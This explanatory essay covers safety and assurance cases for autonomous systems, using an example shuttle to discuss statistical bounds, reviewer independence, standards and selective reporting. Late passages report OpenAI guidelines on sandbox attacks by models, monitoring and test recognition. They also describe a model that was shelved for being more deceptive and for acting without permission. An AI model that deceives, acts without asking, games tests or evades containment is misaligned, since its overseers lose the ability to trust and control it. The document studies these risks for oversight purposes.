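Real cases can have hundreds of parts, so engineers often draw them as trees in Goal Structuring Notation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a pipe-following underwater vehicle whose team used this notation alongside bowtie diagrams, which show a hazard in the middle with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. A tree makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing supporting it, but doesn't show whether the evidence for the other claims is any good.

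### Adding up the evidence

When the shuttle breaks its rule, either an assumption was false or all the assumptions held and it failed anyway. This gives a limit on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption is violated) + P(failure when all assumptions hold)

The true figure may be lower, because a violated assumption doesn't always cause a failure. For example, the shuttle would still stop in time from 5 m/s on the wet road that halved its braking.

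If the proof is correct and its equations fit the vehicle, the probability of failure is zero when all assumptions hold. The engineers then have to find out how often an assumption is violated. Suppose they check every assumption in 1,000 representative encounters and find no violation. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3% per encounter at 95% confidence. Failures can occur only when an assumption is violated, so the same limit applies to the failure rate, and the evidence doesn't support a claim of zero even if the proof is perfect.

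Reaching one in a million by the same method takes about 3 million encounters. At 200 a day, one shuttle would need 41 years. A hundred shuttles would need five months, provided the encounters were independent and nobody changed the vehicles in the meantime.

The engineers could have reached 0.3% without any proof, by counting 1,000 encounters in which the shuttle kept its distance. Using the proof can even give a worse figure. If braking fell below the required 3.85 m/s² in four of the encounters but the shuttle stopped safely each time, the limit based on the proof's assumptions rises to about 0.9%, while the direct count still gives 0.3%.

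But the proof shows engineers what to measure, and they can measure braking repeatedly on an empty street without waiting for a pedestrian to step into the road. They can also enforce some assumptions, for example with a speed limiter, instead of estimating how often they hold, although they then need evidence that the limiter works.

Evidence for a set of assumptions is stronger when the same encounters tested all of them. Suppose five teams each check one assumption in a separate 1,000 encounters. Each team's limit is 0.3%, so the total is 1.5%. Each team also has a 5% chance of being misled, so confidence in the total may be as low as 75%. To keep it at 95%, each team needs 99% confidence, which raises its limit to 0.46% and the total to 2.3%. That is nearly eight times the limit from a single campaign that checked all five assumptions in the same 1,000 encounters, even though the five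 teams collected five times as much data.

When the target failure rate is very low, doubts about the argument itself can matter more than any of this. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the proof contains a serious mistake, and that a shuttle with such a mistake would fail once in 1,000 encounters. That doubt alone contributes a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per encounter, which is ten times a target of one in a million. A second proof by other people, from a separately written model, might reduce the doubt, but running the same proof checker again won't remove it.

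### Who checked the case

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and calls this a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate therefore shows that the system met the rules in force. The paper found that most standards at the time barely covered autonomy or uncertainty. It also notes that many existing standards are not used by any regulator, so a maker's compliance with a standard does not mean that a regulator has relied on it.

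Reviewers vary in how independent they are of a system's maker. The reviewer might be a colleague, another department, a consultancy that the maker pays, or a government inspector. To judge a reviewer's independence, readers need to know who chose the material the reviewer saw, whether the reviewer could have stopped the launch, and whether the reviewer needed permission to publish. For example, METR published its doubts about the measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had the right to review the text first.

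Reviewers also need a system they can examine. The 2026 workshop report describes DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff decide what each emergency patient needs. It applies rules written by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other information, then suggests diagnoses and tests for a clinician to accept or reject. An outside doctor can read a rule and disagree with it, which nobody can do with a single number inside a neural network.

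A reviewer sometimes has to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. The reviewer could not tell the two apart from a log of speeds alone.

### What current documents ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an argument for safety instead of a fixed set of tests. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires makers to build this argument, called a safety case, from claims. It also includes long lists of prompts, which are topics for makers to consider. The lists are aimed at light road vehicles, but many of the prompts suit other machines.

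The third edition, from March 2023, added driverless lorries and is the newest listed in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue. Its scope clause describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own items. A shuttle maker could therefore work through every prompt and still have an inadequate case because it had not considered standing passengers.

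ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. ISO can publish a technical specification before a subject is ready for a full international standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary. It describes the older ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for vehicles at the higher levels of automation, where the driver may stop watching the road or there is no driver.

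In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which uses the term *learning assurance* for evidence about the training data and the training process, including whether the model will work on inputs it hasn't seen. For the shuttle, this would mean examining both the detector's scores and how the developers collected and labelled its images.

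OpenAI's proposal concerns systems still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

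Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. They should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track how often a model recognises that it is in a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should block further progress if such recognition crosses set thresholds. To check containment, they should use models from the training run to attack the sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to hold them. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the monitoring system should pause the run automatically.

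The guidelines also require someone other than the case's author to look for holes in the case, write a dissent and give a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case's contents, and a new problem that might invalidate the case should trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

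By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to staff use, and from there to public use. But the September guidelines don't cover deployment, the three reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the November document says only that a board committee "may" oversee the decisions.

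The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the September list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, and would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This last suggestion seems right, for the same reason that the shuttle's makers should record near misses.

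### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them have usually already decided on the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

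An assurance case can mislead without containing a false statement if it reports only a successful series of tests and leaves out the failed attempts before it. Suppose a shuttle fails on 3% of runs, and its makers want 100 runs in a row without a failure. Each attempt at this has about a 5% chance of succeeding. But if the team excuses every failure, blaming a dirty lens or a badly placed dummy, and restarts the count without changing the shuttle, it has a 62% chance of getting a clean series within 20 attempts.

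Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar with AI. He is responding to proposals that a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to let the work continue, so companies would carry on as before with a "stamp of approval".

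He also objects that a case about deployment ignores other dangers, such as theft of the model. A company that plans to stop only when danger is close is like a driver who plans to brake near a cliff edge and may find the brakes weaker than expected.

His prediction about auditors is uncertain, and some evidence suggests that a company will act on bad results. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users, so the decision doesn't show what a company would do with a model that its customers loved and only outsiders had reason to fear. Westover's objection is weaker for the shuttle's brakes, because an auditor can measure them.

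Some remedies take little effort. Before testing starts, the makers can write down the acceptable failure rate, the number of runs and the grounds for excluding a run. They can then report every run, which would have exposed the 19 discarded series. They can also give somebody the time and access to argue the opposite case, as OpenAI's guidelines propose, and publish the dissent beside the reply. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong.

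A regulator could also test the reviewers by planting a mistake in a draft assurance case, as engineers plant faults in software. If the reviewers approve a stopping distance that omits reaction time, their approval is weak evidence that the rest of the case is correct.

These remedies counter wishful thinking and selective reporting, but they don't provide a missing method of measurement. They therefore leave unanswered Westover's deeper objection that nobody knows what a convincing case for a very capable model would contain.

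### Six questions to ask

1. What exactly is the claim, and which version, use and conditions does it cover?
2. What did people compare the system with, and how do they know that this is what users and bystanders need?
3. Does the evidence cover every case in a model, a random sample of real use, or cases that somebody picked?
4. What does the conclusion assume, and how often has anyone checked those assumptions where the system runs?
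5. Who looked for mistakes, what did they find, and could they have stopped the release?
6. What result would make the maker withdraw the claim?

A brochure that describes the shuttle as "formally verified" shows at most that somebody proved some property of a model of the shuttle. The council should ask for the theorem in plain words, its assumptions, and a list of the parts of the vehicle that the proof leaves out. If the theorem is the 2 m rule for stationary obstacles, the council should next request measurements of braking and detection from the actual route, including some taken on a wet day.

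"Validated in simulation" might mean that engineers compared the simulator with real drives, or only that they ran the shuttle's software in it. Suppose they ran the software through a million random encounters, in the same proportions as on the street, without a failure. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of real encounters that end in failure although the simulator predicts a pass. The million runs limit the simulated rate to 0.0003%. If engineers also replayed 1,000 representative real encounters in the simulator and the outcomes always matched, that share is at most 0.3%.

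The total is 0.3003%, and it holds with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% limits. Another million simulated runs would hardly change it. The council should therefore ask for more replayed encounters, and ask which streets and weather they came from.

"Passed all safety tests" supports only the claim that one version passed the tests on a particular list. The council should ask for the list, the reason for each test, the number of attempts and any results the team discarded. For an AI model, it should also ask whether the tests had appeared in the training data and whether the model could recognise them. Even if the list were 40 encounters drawn at random, passing them all would leave the upper limit on the failure rate at about 7%. The council could draw its own random sample of 60 encounters from a normal month's service and send an observer with a tape measure. If the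 shuttle kept its distance every time, the limit would be about 5%, and the council would not have to rely on the maker's choice of tests.
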